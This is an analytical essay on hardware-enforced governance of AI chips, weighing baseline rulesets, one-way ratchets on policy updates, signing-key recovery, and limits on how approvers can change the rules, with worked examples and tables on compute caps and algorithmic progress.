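Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because it guarantees that some kinds of computation are always permitted. Aarne and Petrie add that it would prevent anyone from censoring small models everywhere. If the approvers banned a small model in version 8 of the policy, an owner with a few chips could still revert to the baseline and run it.

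The proposals differ on when an owner may return a chip to the baseline. In the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues, owners could do so at any time, and this right would be irrevocable. In the 2025 papers, chips fall back to the baseline when a policy or licence expires. With a right to revert at any time, an owner who installed version 8 and then discovered that it reports their work to a government could escape immediately. If the baseline were available only after expiry, the owner would have to wait for version 8 to expire, and the approvers choose how long that takes.

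A right to revert also creates a loophole. If the baseline limits only cluster size, an owner could train a model up to the cap under version 7, revert, and continue training it on a small cluster with no FLOP count or safety tests. Chips could prevent this by encrypting models trained under the full rules, with keys that don't work in baseline mode. But then an owner whose policy expired would lose access to their most advanced models, unless the approvers had signed them.

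The baseline makes a refusal to renew much less threatening. Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline permits most uses other than research, a separate way to extend old policies might be unnecessary. They also think states would be more willing to give up their vetoes, because an outvoted state could decline version 8 and use the baseline instead.

However, they expect major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The state with the most advanced research would lose the most if every chip fell back to the baseline, so a state that was behind could demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could also hold its rivals to small clusters while it trained the largest models. Extensions would therefore still be useful for research chips, even if other chips no longer needed them.

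### A rule that nobody can repair

The baseline has to be exempt from rollback protection, because it is installed at the factory and must still run however high the counter goes. For instance, the chip could keep the baseline in read-only memory and run it regardless of the counter's value.

Suppose someone then discovers a way to make the baseline count 10,000 chips as 200. With ordinary firmware, the approvers would release a correction and raise the counter so that the old version stopped working, but they can't do that to the baseline. Honest owners might install a corrected version, but owners who wanted to use the loophole would keep the old one. If chips had to accept corrections, the approvers could issue a "correction" that permitted nothing. Petrie and Aarne call the inability to patch a fallback without users' cooperation a major downside. I see no way around it, since the same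 property protects owners from such a "correction".

 

Keeping the baseline small would help, because counting chips and measuring bandwidth takes much less code than counting FLOP across a whole data centre, and engineers can check a short program more thoroughly. But even a short program relies on cryptographic signatures. If a quantum computer could one day forge them, its operator could fake approval for any training run, and no update could force owners to adopt a stronger signature scheme.

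Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very challenging to build into early versions of the technology, and suggest that designers could perhaps add it later. Owners would then have the least protection at the start, when the firmware has the most bugs and policies might last only a month. Chips already in use might also lack suitable protected memory for a baseline.

### Lost signing keys

Suppose all five states must sign each update, and a fire destroys one state's only copy of its key. The other four can't replace the key, because changing the list of approvers also requires all five signatures. Under lockdown, all the chips would stop when the current policy expired, and nobody could restart them. With a baseline, the chips would be permanently limited to small clusters and approved workloads. If the chips defaulted to the last valid policy, they would keep running, but their rules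 could never change.

A stolen key is easier to replace if the state still has a copy, because the state can then help sign the update that retires the stolen key. Until chips install that update, the thief can sign anything the state could.

A recovery rule that let four approving states replace the fifth's key after 90 days of silence could deprive the fifth state of its veto, because a chip can't verify that the state has really been silent. If the state sent out a signed objection, chip owners in the other four states could keep it from reaching their chips. Key backups avoid this problem. For example, a state could split its key into five parts, store them in different cities, and rebuild the key from any three, though a thief would also need only three.

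### Blocked deliveries

Renewals can fail to arrive even when every key is safe. A war might cut a country's cables, or an attacker might disable the servers that distribute them. Blocking renewals completely would be difficult if one public file served every chip, because someone could carry it across a border on a drive.

If chips lock down when their policy expires, a blockade that outlasts the policy stops every governed chip in the country, which could make blockades attractive to an attacker. If chips continue under the last valid policy, a blockade achieves nothing, but any owner can avoid new rules forever by claiming that updates never arrive. If chips fall back to a baseline policy, a blockade stops only large-scale work, and an owner who fakes one can run only small clusters.

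A grace period after the end date would give honest owners time to fix a connection, but an owner who wanted to avoid version 8 could use it to stay on the old policy for longer.

### Hospitals and power grids

Suppose a hospital uses 16 governed chips to run a model that reads medical scans. Under lockdown, the service stops on the expiry date, even though the hospital has never trained a model. The baseline in the earlier example has a limit of 256 chips, so the hospital is well within it. If each scan is 100 megabytes and outside traffic can average 10 megabytes per second, the cluster could receive about 8,600 scans a day.

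Many hospitals would rent computing from a large data centre instead. If the data centre runs 10,000 chips as one cluster, the operator would have to divide them into groups of at most 256 before they could work under the baseline. The operator could usually do this for trained models, since each copy needs relatively few chips, but would have to reorganise the network just as the policy expired. It would be safer to run these services under the baseline from the start, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for critical systems, so that expiry doesn't affect them.

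A power grid might be harder to protect. Suppose its operator depends on a forecasting program that is too large for a small cluster and that the approvers have permanently approved. The program would keep running after the policy expired. But if engineers fixed a security hole in it, the repaired version would have a different hash, and the chips would reject it until the approvers signed again. If the approvers still disagreed, the operator would have to run the program with the hole or shut it down. A cautious operator would keep enough ordinary computers to run a simpler forecast.

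## Ratchets that let rules change in one direction only

A baseline ruleset protects small-scale work, but approvers can still change the rules above that minimum however they like. A ratchet lets them change those rules in only one direction.

Let P(old) be the set of workloads that the current ruleset permits, and P(new) the set that an update would permit. A chip with a loosen-only ratchet accepts the update only if P(new) contains all of P(old), so every workload permitted today stays permitted. A chip with a tighten-only ratchet accepts it only if P(old) contains all of P(new), so every workload forbidden today stays forbidden.

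Approvers can't get around a ratchet in small steps. If version 8 permits everything that version 7 did, and version 9 permits everything that version 8 did, then version 9 permits everything that version 7 did. Approvers can get around a limit on how far one update may move a cap, because ten small cuts can add up to a large one.

Many changes loosen the rules in some ways and tighten them in others. Suppose the rules cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP and clusters at 100,000 chips, and the approvers agree to double the training cap and halve the cluster limit. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 40,000 chips becomes legal, and a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 80,000 chips becomes illegal. Neither the old nor the new set of legal workloads contains the other, so a ratchet that allows only tightening and one that allows only loosening would both reject the update.

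| Update | Loosen-only ratchet | Tighten-only ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Double the training cap | Accepts | Refuses |
| Halve the cluster limit | Refuses | Accepts |
| Double the training cap and halve the cluster limit | Refuses | Refuses |
| Permit one named weather simulation at any size | Accepts | Refuses |
| Replace one safety test with another | Refuses, unless every model that passed the old test also passes the new one | Refuses, unless every model that passes the new test would have passed the old one |

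A chip that accepts only looser rules makes bargaining harder. One state might accept a higher training cap only because another accepts smaller clusters in return. The chip would install the higher cap but reject the lower limit on cluster size, so the state that wanted smaller clusters would have no reason to sign.

The literature on governed chips uses the word "ratchet" in two opposite senses. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues used it for the danger that approvers will use forced updates to impose more and more intrusive rules. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie used it for a protection against this danger, a limit under which rules can only become more permissive.

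### Telling which way an update goes

If a ruleset consists of numerical caps, the chip can compare each new cap with the old one. An update loosens the rules if no cap goes down, and tightens them if no cap goes up. The check takes a few lines of code, which helps because ordinary updates must not be able to rewrite the ratchet. Designers would also have to record which direction is stricter for each setting, since raising some settings, such as the number of safety tests a model must pass, tightens the rules.

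The effect of a numerical limit depends on the code that measures workloads. If version 8 kept the cap at 10^26 FLOP but counted every operation twice, it would halve the cap in practice. A chip that rejects tighter limits but compares only the numbers would still install it. Ordinary updates would therefore also have to be barred from changing the measuring code, which makes mistakes in that code hard to fix.

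If updates can replace the code, the chip has to compare two arbitrary programs, and no method can do this correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, states that no program can correctly answer a given question about the behavior of every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

If rulesets can run arbitrary programs, no checker can always tell whether one ruleset permits nothing beyond what another permits. For any program, one can write a ruleset that runs the program to its end and then permits every workload. If the program never ends, the ruleset never permits anything. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether the program ends by comparing this ruleset with one that forbids everything, but computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this.

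The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but the chip could still use a cautious one that refuses every update it can't show to be a loosening. The chip would then never install a tightening by mistake, but it would sometimes refuse a legitimate loosening because it couldn't find a proof. The chip could also cut off any check after a fixed time. It would then be possible in principle to determine whether an update is a loosening, but trying every possible workload would still take far too long.

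### Adding exceptions and checks

The chip can avoid the comparison if it never replaces the old ruleset. It keeps the old rules and joins each new clause to them:

- To loosen, it permits a workload if the old rules permit it **or** the new exception does.
- To tighten, it permits a workload if the old rules permit it **and** the new check does.

An exception joined by OR can't take away anything that the old rules allowed, and a check joined by AND can't allow anything that they refused. This is true whatever the new clause contains, so the chip doesn't have to analyse the clause. A loosen-only chip could accept a complicated exception for drug-discovery software, and even if the approvers had written it badly or dishonestly, owners could still do everything the old rules allowed.

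The chip has to stop a new clause from interfering with the old ones, so each clause would have to run separately, with a time limit. Otherwise, an exception could tighten the rules in practice by writing to the old rules' memory or using up all the guarantee processor's time.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a clause crashes. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar, an open-source language for access rules developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), ignores any rule that produces an error. This is safe for an exception, because an ignored exception permits nothing. But if a chip ignored a crashed check, an owner could get past the check by finding a workload that crashed it. If the chip instead treated a crash as a refusal, a faulty check might block every workload, and on a tighten-only chip nobody could remove the check.

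Whether later rules can loosen a limit also depends on how designers write the original rules. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. If a governed chip worked this way and its training cap were a "forbid" rule, adding a permission for larger runs would have no effect, because the cap would override it. Designers of a loosen-only chip would need to write the cap as a permission, such as "permit runs below 10^26 FLOP", so that later permissions could extend it.

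A chip that skips a version could miss a clause. Suppose version 8 adds a clause that checks cluster size, version 9 adds one that checks model size, and an owner goes straight from version 7 to version 9. If version 9 contains only its own clause, the chip never checks cluster size. To prevent this, each update could include all the earlier clauses, or the chip could require every version to be installed in order.

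The list of clauses would also keep growing. After ten years of monthly updates, a chip would have to keep 120 clauses, many of them obsolete. Eventually the approvers would want to replace the list with a shorter ruleset that has the same effect, and then the chip would need a way to compare the two after all.

### Comparing access policies automatically

Cloud companies already compare rulesets automatically, using simplified rule languages to which Rice's theorem doesn't apply. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that makes the comparison a ratchet needs by checking whether one access policy is "less-or-equally-permissive" than another.

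Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It joins the "allow" rules with OR, then excludes anything that a "deny" rule covers. To test whether policy X is at least as strict as policy Y, it uses a program called a solver to check whether X's formula implies Y's. If not, the solver finds a request that X allows and Y refuses. AWS explains on its security blog that running the test in both directions shows whether one policy is strictly less permissive than the other.

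In the paper's example, one policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. The other lets everyone read all the course files, except that students can't read the answers. The first policy is stricter. The second lets any stranger on the internet open the exam, even though it looks reasonable.

Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of its queries in under 160 milliseconds, although some queries are extremely hard in theory because policies can contain patterns that match many names. Zelkova can answer quickly because the policy language has no loops, so every policy translates into a formula of limited size.

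Cedar's designers gave up some flexibility in the language to make comparing sets of rules more reliable. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues report in *Cedar* (2024) that they excluded general loops and proved that the language's translation into formulas is exact. The solver therefore finds a difference between two sets of rules if and only if one exists. In their tests, writing the formulas and solving them took 75 milliseconds on average.

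AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that sorts each policy change into one of four classes: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. A loosen-only chip would accept equivalent and more permissive changes, and a tighten-only chip would accept equivalent and less permissive ones. In AWS's example, an engineer splits one rule for a photo-sharing app into three simpler ones that seem to mean the same thing. The tool finds that the new version is stricter, because a rule blocking access to private photos now also blocks the photos' owners.

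The approvers could run the solver on a large computer and attach the resulting proof to the update. The guarantee processor would then only have to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. But the checking code would need to be right the first time. Disselkoen and colleagues found 4 bugs while proving properties of Cedar and 21 more through automated testing, even though the project was built around careful verification.

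These tools compare rules about a fixed list of facts, such as who is asking and which file they want. A rule for AI chips could refer to a similar list of facts, such as the FLOP count and cluster size. But a safety test is a program, so the tools could only treat its result as one more fact. They could verify that requiring an extra test makes a rule stricter, but not whether a new version of a test is stricter than the old one.

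### One-way limits in operating systems and credentials

Tighten-only limits are common in computer security. The OpenBSD operating system, for example, has a setting called *securelevel* with four levels of protection. According to its documentation, the superuser (the account with full control of the machine) can raise the level at any time. Once the system has entered secure mode, only init, the first program the system runs, can lower it. At the highest level, even the superuser can't change the firewall's rules or set the clock back.

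The documentation acknowledges that this may seem draconian and calls it a last line of defence in case an attacker takes over the superuser account. A tighten-only chip would have a similar purpose, guarding against a captured quorum. The same page says that someone with access to the kernel's built-in debugger can change the level, so administrators have to lock the debugger as well.

A related OpenBSD feature lets a program give up powers it no longer needs. The *pledge(2)* manual lists about three dozen groups of system functions. A program names the groups it still needs, and the system normally kills it if it tries to use anything else. The program can shorten its list later but can't lengthen it. However, if it launches another program, the new one starts without restrictions unless the first program set some for it in advance.

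Both features reset on restart. A restarted machine begins again at a lower security level, and a restarted program can ask for a longer list, so an administrator who tightens too far loses a few minutes. A ratchet on a governed chip would have to survive restarts, because otherwise an owner could escape it by switching the chip off and on. A rule tightened too far by mistake would therefore stay in place for years.

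*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes another precedent, a credential for online services that any holder can narrow but not widen before passing it on. The service first uses a secret key to compute a tag, a fingerprint that only someone with the key could produce. To add a condition such as "read only", the holder uses the current tag as the key for computing a new one, then passes on the condition and the new tag but not the old tag. The recipient can add more conditions in the same way but cannot remove the existing ones, because that would require an earlier tag they never received. The service can recompute the whole chain, and it grants a request only if every condition holds.

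Governed chips could use macaroons as operating licences, since anyone holding a macaroon can add conditions to it. The owner of a data centre could add a cap of 10^24 FLOP to a licence before giving it to a customer, without asking the approvers. Checking an ordinary macaroon requires the secret key, so the chips would need a variant with public keys, which the macaroons paper outlines. But macaroons restrict only the people who receive them, because the service that issues them can always issue a new one with fewer conditions. A ratchet against approvers has to restrict the issuers.

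### Voluntary updates

The simplest loosen-only ratchet is to make updates optional, which doesn't require the chip to compare new rules with old ones. Aarne and Petrie point out that owners will then install only updates that give them additional options. An owner who distrusts the approvers can ignore every update, and so doesn't have to worry that a future version will, for example, make the chip report to a government.

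Voluntary updates differ slightly from a ratchet based on sets of workloads, because owners judge an update as a whole. An owner with many small clusters might accept a halved cluster limit in exchange for a doubled training cap. Owners could also choose a policy that tightens their own rules, for instance to keep a promise to a rival, but a strict loosen-only ratchet would refuse it.

Owners can also be pressured into installing voluntary updates. Approvers could bundle a restriction with something owners badly need, such as a fix for a security hole that lets thieves copy their models. If up-to-date chips were also blocked from sharing advanced models with outdated ones, a company that depended on those models would have to update, whatever else the new version contained. If the chip had rollback protection, the company couldn't then go back to the old version.

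A chip could combine both protections by installing an update only if the owner agrees and the update loosens the rules. This would prevent bundling, but it would also prevent voluntary commitments unless owners could make them separately, for instance through licence conditions that expire.

### The case for loosen-only rules

The argument for a loosen-only ratchet is that buyers know at purchase the strictest rules a chip will ever have. They can read those rules and decline to buy the chip if they are too strict. After the sale, no update can forbid anything the original rules permit, even if it comes from a captured quorum, a hostile coalition or someone with stolen keys.

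A loosen-only ratchet protects owners fully only if the chip keeps running under its last valid policy after that policy expires. Otherwise, approvers could stop the chip by letting the policy expire. The ratchet also protects only permissions that approvers have granted permanently. They could instead grant every new permission as a one-year exception, which would leave the owner no better off once it ended.

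A loosen-only ratchet also measures harm by what an owner's own chips can do. Suppose three of the five approvers sign an exception that raises the training cap to 10^27 FLOP for a type of chip used mainly in their own countries. The ratchet would allow it because no chip has lost anything. A fourth state, still held to 10^26 FLOP, would probably consider itself worse off.

If the chips are meant to reduce risk, the main question is whether the first rules will cover dangers that appear later. Aarne and Petrie think that in many cases it would be better to start with fairly permissive rules and add restrictions when evidence justifies them. A loosen-only ratchet prevents this. If researchers discover in the third year that a certain kind of training run is dangerous and the first rules permit it, the chips will continue to allow it. Approvers also can't add new types of mechanism, such as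 licences that they can withhold from an owner who failed an audit. Owners may see this as the purpose of the ratchet, but it also protects owners who should be denied a licence.

A strict loosen-only chip would also refuse some repairs, such as a correction to firmware that undercounts FLOP, because the correction would tighten the rules. If updates were voluntary, owners could install the correction but nobody could force them to, which Aarne and Petrie note as a potentially significant drawback.

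### Starting with strict rules

A loosen-only ratchet makes more sense if the first rules are much stricter than anyone expects to need. Aarne and Petrie describe one such scenario. A major incident convinces governments that the risks from advanced AI are real, but nobody knows how large they are, so governments treat large workloads as dangerous unless shown to be safe. The first ruleset bans everything above a moderate FLOP threshold, and each later update adds an exception for a particular type of work.

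At first, older chips without these restrictions would make up almost all the world's computing power. The new chips would go only to data centres that run specific approved models. Governments would meanwhile pause frontier research, which would gradually move to the new chips as it resumed. With more exceptions, the new chips could take over most of the work of running finished models, as well as important non-AI work. The approvers could also add a mechanism to control how people use the most advanced models. Research chips would send those models only to chips with that mechanism installed.

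This order avoids the main weakness of loosen-only rules because it forbids an unforeseen danger from the start instead of permitting it. It also keeps the strict starting rules in place when approvers disagree. If every approver has a veto, the state least worried about AI can block new restrictions under ordinary updates, but here the most worried state can block every exception.

The scenario still has a serious problem, because the approvers can't withdraw an exception for a model that later turns out to be dangerous. Careful approvers would therefore add exceptions slowly, leaving owners with very limited chips for longer. If older chips remained easy to get, developers would have a strong reason to keep using them, so the plan also depends on governments restricting older chips, which is a separate and difficult task.

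### The case for tighten-only rules

A tighten-only ratchet protects those who rely on a restriction. A state might slow its own AI programme because every chip in the world has a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It wants to know that the cap will still exist in ten years, after elections, trade disputes and corporate lobbying for a higher one. A veto would let it refuse to sign any increase, but it might lose its key or come under military pressure, or a future government might trade the veto away. Under a tighten-only ratchet, nobody can raise the cap, even with the signatures of all five states.

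A tighten-only ratchet works only if owners have to install updates, so the chips need rollback protection and an expiry date. With a loosen-only ratchet, an expiry date undermines the ratchet's protection.

Permanence helps only if the restriction was right. Suppose an engineer types a compute limit of 10^16 operations instead of 10^26, and the approvers sign the file without noticing. A single modern chip reaches 10^16 operations within seconds, so every governed chip that installs the update becomes practically useless, and the ratchet blocks any later update that would raise the limit. An attacker who stole enough signing keys could do the same on purpose. The approvers could later reverse the damage on chips that accept ordinary updates, but on tighten-only chips it would be permanent.

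Less dramatic mistakes are more likely. The approvers might ban a training method that later turns out to be the safest available, or write a safety test that rejects a class of harmless models. They may also be less willing to agree to a rule if they know it can never be relaxed. A state might sign a two-year cut in the cap but refuse a permanent one. The ratchet would then produce weaker rules than ordinary updates would.

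A tighten-only ratchet also lets approvers keep tightening the rules through valid updates until the chip permits nothing. Limiting the size of each step would only slow this down. If each update could at most halve the cap, ten updates could reduce a cap of 10^26 FLOP to about 10^23. The chip needs a floor that no update can go below, such as the baseline ruleset. Owners would then know the worst case, but they could still permanently lose permissions above the floor.

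### A cap of 10^26 FLOP over five years

Progress in algorithms changes the effect of a cap even if nobody updates it. Using 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites this estimate and a similar one of nine months for image classification.

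A halving time of 8.4 months means that each FLOP achieves about 2.7 times as much after one year and 141 times as much after five. The table applies this rate to a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The second column shows the effect of leaving the cap unchanged, which is the strictest outcome a loosen-only ratchet allows. The third shows how far the approvers would have to lower the cap to keep out the same capabilities, which they could do only under a tighten-only ratchet or ordinary updates. The last column assumes chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP a second.

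| Years after the start | FLOP needed at the start to match a run of 10^26 now | Cap that keeps out the same capabilities | Chips needed to reach the lowered cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 660 |
| 4 | 5.3 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 245 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 7.1 × 10^23 | 91 |

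Under the loosen-only ratchet, the cap allows steadily more capable models as algorithms improve, and the approvers can only make this worse by raising it. The cap would still slow developers considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, a developer starting at 10^26 FLOP without a cap would have 125 times the raw compute after three years. With better algorithms as well, its effective compute would be about 2,400 times the starting level, compared with 20 times for a developer held to the cap, who would gain from better algorithms alone.

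The same report says that the largest runs have probably already exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would therefore restrict the leading developers immediately, and they would be unlikely to accept a tighten-only ratchet that could never let them return to their current scale.

Designers of a loosen-only chip could allow for future progress by starting with a lower cap. To block for five years any training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today, they would start at 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But compute requirements might halve faster than every 8.4 months. At the fast end of the confidence interval, the cap would have to start at about 10^22 FLOP, which a single chip reaches in less than four months. A general cap that low would exclude most useful training. This is a good reason to loosen through exceptions for specific types of work, as in the strict-start scenario, instead of relying on one number.

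The uncertainty causes the opposite problem under a tighten-only ratchet. Suppose the approvers lower the cap every year, assuming that computing needs halve every 8.4 months, when they actually halve every 14.3 months. After five years the cap would be about one-eighth of what it needed to be, and nobody could raise it. Approvers could reduce this risk by tightening only after measuring progress, but measurement takes time. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less computing. It needs at least three such models to estimate a rate, so developers will already have trained them by the time approvers have an estimate.

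Algorithmic progress may not be steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains came from very few changes. The switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023 computing levels. Most of the rest came from one change in how developers divide computing between model size and training data. A schedule that lowers the cap by the same proportion every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly too loose. The gains were also much smaller for small training runs, so a rate measured on large runs might overstate what small clusters can do.

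Other estimates are far higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of 3 but warns that AI systems may soon automate much of the research behind better algorithms, which would speed up the decline.

Lowering the cap stops helping once it falls below the compute an owner can use under the baseline. If the baseline allows any work on clusters of up to 256 chips, one cluster can perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The cap in the table falls below that after about four years if it halves every 8.4 months, or within the first year if it shrinks 60-fold a year. From then on, an owner could revert to the baseline and train the model that the cap was meant to prevent. A tighten-only ratchet couldn't stop this, because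 it can't prohibit anything the baseline allows.

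## Limits on changing the limits

A ratchet or minimum lifetime protects people only while the code enforcing it stays in place, and the published designs let updates replace that code. In the designs by Petrie and colleagues and by Petrie and Aarne, an update can also change the list of approvers and the number of signatures the next update needs.

This flexibility is useful if a state loses its key, splits in two, or becomes a major AI power years after the chips went on sale. But it also lets the approvers remove any limit in ordinary firmware without breaking that limit.

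### Removing a limit in two steps

Suppose five states are approvers and an ordinary update needs signatures from any three of them. To protect each state's seat, the designers require all five signatures for an update that removes an approver. Three states want to expel the other two.

1. They sign version 8, which deletes the special condition and changes nothing else. Nobody loses a seat, so the condition doesn't apply and three signatures are enough.
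2. They sign version 9, which removes the other two states. The chip no longer has a special condition for removals, so three signatures are enough again.

Two updates can defeat a 30-day minimum lifetime. Version 8 has a lifetime of 90 days and deletes the minimum, and version 9 has a lifetime of one day. Both updates obey every rule in force when the chip installs them.

The condition has to cover itself, so that deleting it also takes five signatures. The same protection has to extend to everything the condition depends on, including the signature check, the approver list and the code that installs updates. Otherwise, an update could bypass the condition by changing the code that counts signatures.

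Constitutions have a similar gap. Under Article V of the US Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the article doesn't expressly protect that rule from amendment. Lawyers have long debated whether one amendment could delete the rule and a second could then change the Senate. The same question arises about Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which bars amendments that would abandon human dignity or the federal structure. A court could consider the two amendments together and strike them down as an evasion, but a chip checks one update at a time, so its designers have to close the gap in advance.

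### Where to put a limit

A chip starts in stages. The first code to run is in read-only memory, built into the silicon during manufacture. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and loads it, and that piece may check and load another. Earlier code determines which later code runs, so a limit is only as secure as the earliest code that someone can replace.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it after sale | Main drawback |
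|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory | Nobody | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| One-time fuses | Whoever can blow more fuses, in one direction only | Fuses store values, and other code has to act on them |
| Firmware under a separate key | The holders of that key | Owners have to trust those holders |
| Ordinary updatable firmware | The approvers of ordinary updates | The limit doesn't bind the approvers |

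A fuse that sets the minimum lifetime at 30 days has no effect if updatable code reads it, because the next version of that code can ignore the fuse. Code in read-only memory has to read the fuse and enforce the minimum. Fuses are most useful for decisions that designers want to postpone. For example, the chip could leave the factory with no minimum lifetime, and the approvers could later blow a fuse that permanently switches one on.

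An owner might also attack the fuses physically. Petrie and colleagues considered this in 2024 for fuses meant to disable a chip after tampering. They favoured antifuses, which start as a gap in a circuit and become a permanent connection, because an attacker can't reset them by depositing electrons. They left open whether an automated ion beam could quickly repair the antifuses.

A separate key can belong to a larger quorum, such as all five states. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different types of update could need approval from different stakeholders, so the chip could require both the quorum's and the owner's signatures on any update that removes a protection for owners. This resembles the consent rule in Article V. Owner consent wouldn't suit a limit that protects other states, because a state that relies on a cap doesn't want a rival's data centres to be able to waive it.

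Checking an update only when the chip installs it may not be enough. Suppose the read-only code confirms that version 8 has a lifetime of 90 days, then hands control to version 8, which contains an instruction to halt the chip after one day. To prevent this, the read-only code has to keep running underneath the rules and be the only code that can stop the chip when a policy expires. The rules would run as a restricted program that returns "permit" or "refuse" for each workload and can't read the date. This requires much more read-only code than comparing two dates does. The approvers could still write a rule that refuses all work from the first day, and only a baseline ruleset protects owners from that.

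### The manufacturer's key

In ordinary Secure Boot, the read-only code checks firmware against the manufacturer's public key. If governed chips keep this arrangement, the quorum check is part of the firmware that the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could sign a version whose quorum check accepts any file, and the chip would start it. None of the limits in the old firmware would still apply. Rollback protection wouldn't prevent this, because the manufacturer would give the new version a higher number.

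The manufacturer's government could order it to sign new firmware, and a thief who stole the signing key could do so secretly. That firmware could shut down a rival's chips or remove a cap that other states rely on.

This problem is most serious for the fastest way to deploy governed chips, which is to change the firmware of existing chips. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which run a component with full access to the rest of the GPU. They think using such components would probably require substantial help from the chip's designers. Any limit built this way depends on the manufacturer's good behaviour.

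A dedicated guarantee processor can avoid this if its read-only code checks for the approvers' signatures instead of the manufacturer's. Aarne and Petrie expect the factory to load the approvers' public keys during assembly. The manufacturer would still sign the AI chip's own firmware and could release a version that slows the chip down. Owners could decline it unless the approvers' rules made it compulsory. A limit could stop the approvers from making firmware updates compulsory, but then they couldn't make owners fix security holes in that firmware either.

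Aarne and Petrie also describe a design for states that can't agree on a manufacturer. Two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. Neither manufacturer could secretly remove a limit, because the other bloc's processor would still enforce it. But either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and a two-thirds vote, so two working processors could outvote a faulty one. They warn that using several processors may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

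### Permanent mistakes and broken cryptography

Putting a limit in read-only memory makes its mistakes permanent too. Suppose the code there stores expiry dates as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, a format that many older computer systems use. The count runs out in January 2038, when a chip sold in 2032 could still be in use. The code would read any later expiry date as about 136 years earlier and refuse the update as already expired.

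Permanent code also has to include the method for checking signatures, since an update that could replace the check could remove every other limit. Petrie and Aarne note that progress in AI could speed the arrival of quantum computers that might forge signatures. If signatures could be forged, the quorum would offer no protection, but limits that don't depend on signatures would still hold. For example, a forged update couldn't delete a baseline ruleset held in read-only memory.

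A state might also suspect that a rival had weakened the method on purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A method that nobody can replace for ten years would be an especially attractive target for such tampering.

One precaution is to build in two signature methods that rely on different mathematics and require valid signatures under both, so that a forger would have to break both. This adds more permanent code, and a bug that made either method reject valid signatures would block every future update.

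### Replacing keys and approvers

Approvers will probably need to replace keys more often than signature methods. If ordinary updates can replace keys, three of five states can replace a fourth state's key with a key they control. If the keys are permanent, a state that loses its key can't replace it.

Spare keys could solve part of this problem. The factory could give each chip four public keys for every approving state, in a fixed order, and each state could store its four private keys in different places. Only the earliest key that the state hasn't retired would count towards a quorum. Any later key could retire an earlier one, and the chip would record this by blowing a fuse. A state that lost its first key in a fire could use the second to retire it, without asking the other approvers. A thief who stole the first key couldn't retire the second. If the thief stole the second key and used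 it to retire the first, the state could use the third to retire the second.

For five approvers, this takes 20 keys. Storing a 32-byte hash of each key would use 5,120 one-time fuses, plus 15 more to record retirements. Existing chips probably have too few spare fuses, so the scheme would need new hardware. The chip would also have to receive notice of each retirement, and an owner working with the thief could block it. Including a list of retired keys in every operating licence would limit how long the blocking worked.

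Spare keys let a state change its keys but don't let anyone change which states are approvers. For that, the chip could allow updates to the approver list under two permanent conditions:

- **Consent.** The update can't remove an approver unless that approver has signed it.
- **Blocking power.** The number of approvers minus the number of required signatures, n − k, can't rise.

Suppose five states hold one key each, and an update needs four signatures. Four of the states agree to admit four new approvers, all of which one of the five secretly controls. Without the second condition, the threshold could stay at four, and that state, with five of the nine keys, could approve updates alone. The second condition requires the threshold to rise to at least eight, so the state would still need signatures from three of the other four.

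These conditions make the list hard to abuse but also hard to repair. A state that collapses without signing its own removal stays on the list permanently. If an update needs four of five signatures, updates are still possible after one such collapse, but a second would block them all.

### Limits on what the rules may say

Aarne and Petrie think that limits on the content of future rulesets could make states more willing to give up their vetoes. They also expect such limits to be technically challenging. For instance, it is difficult to write a precise rule that prohibits future rulesets from favouring or disadvantaging particular states.

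This is difficult partly because the chip has no information about states. A ban on clusters of more than 100,000 chips has the same wording everywhere but restricts only the states that have such clusters. Many sensible safety rules would also burden the leading state most, so a limit that blocked every unequal burden would block those rules.

The chip can check some narrower conditions:

| Condition | How the chip enforces it | What it doesn't prevent |
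|---|---|---|
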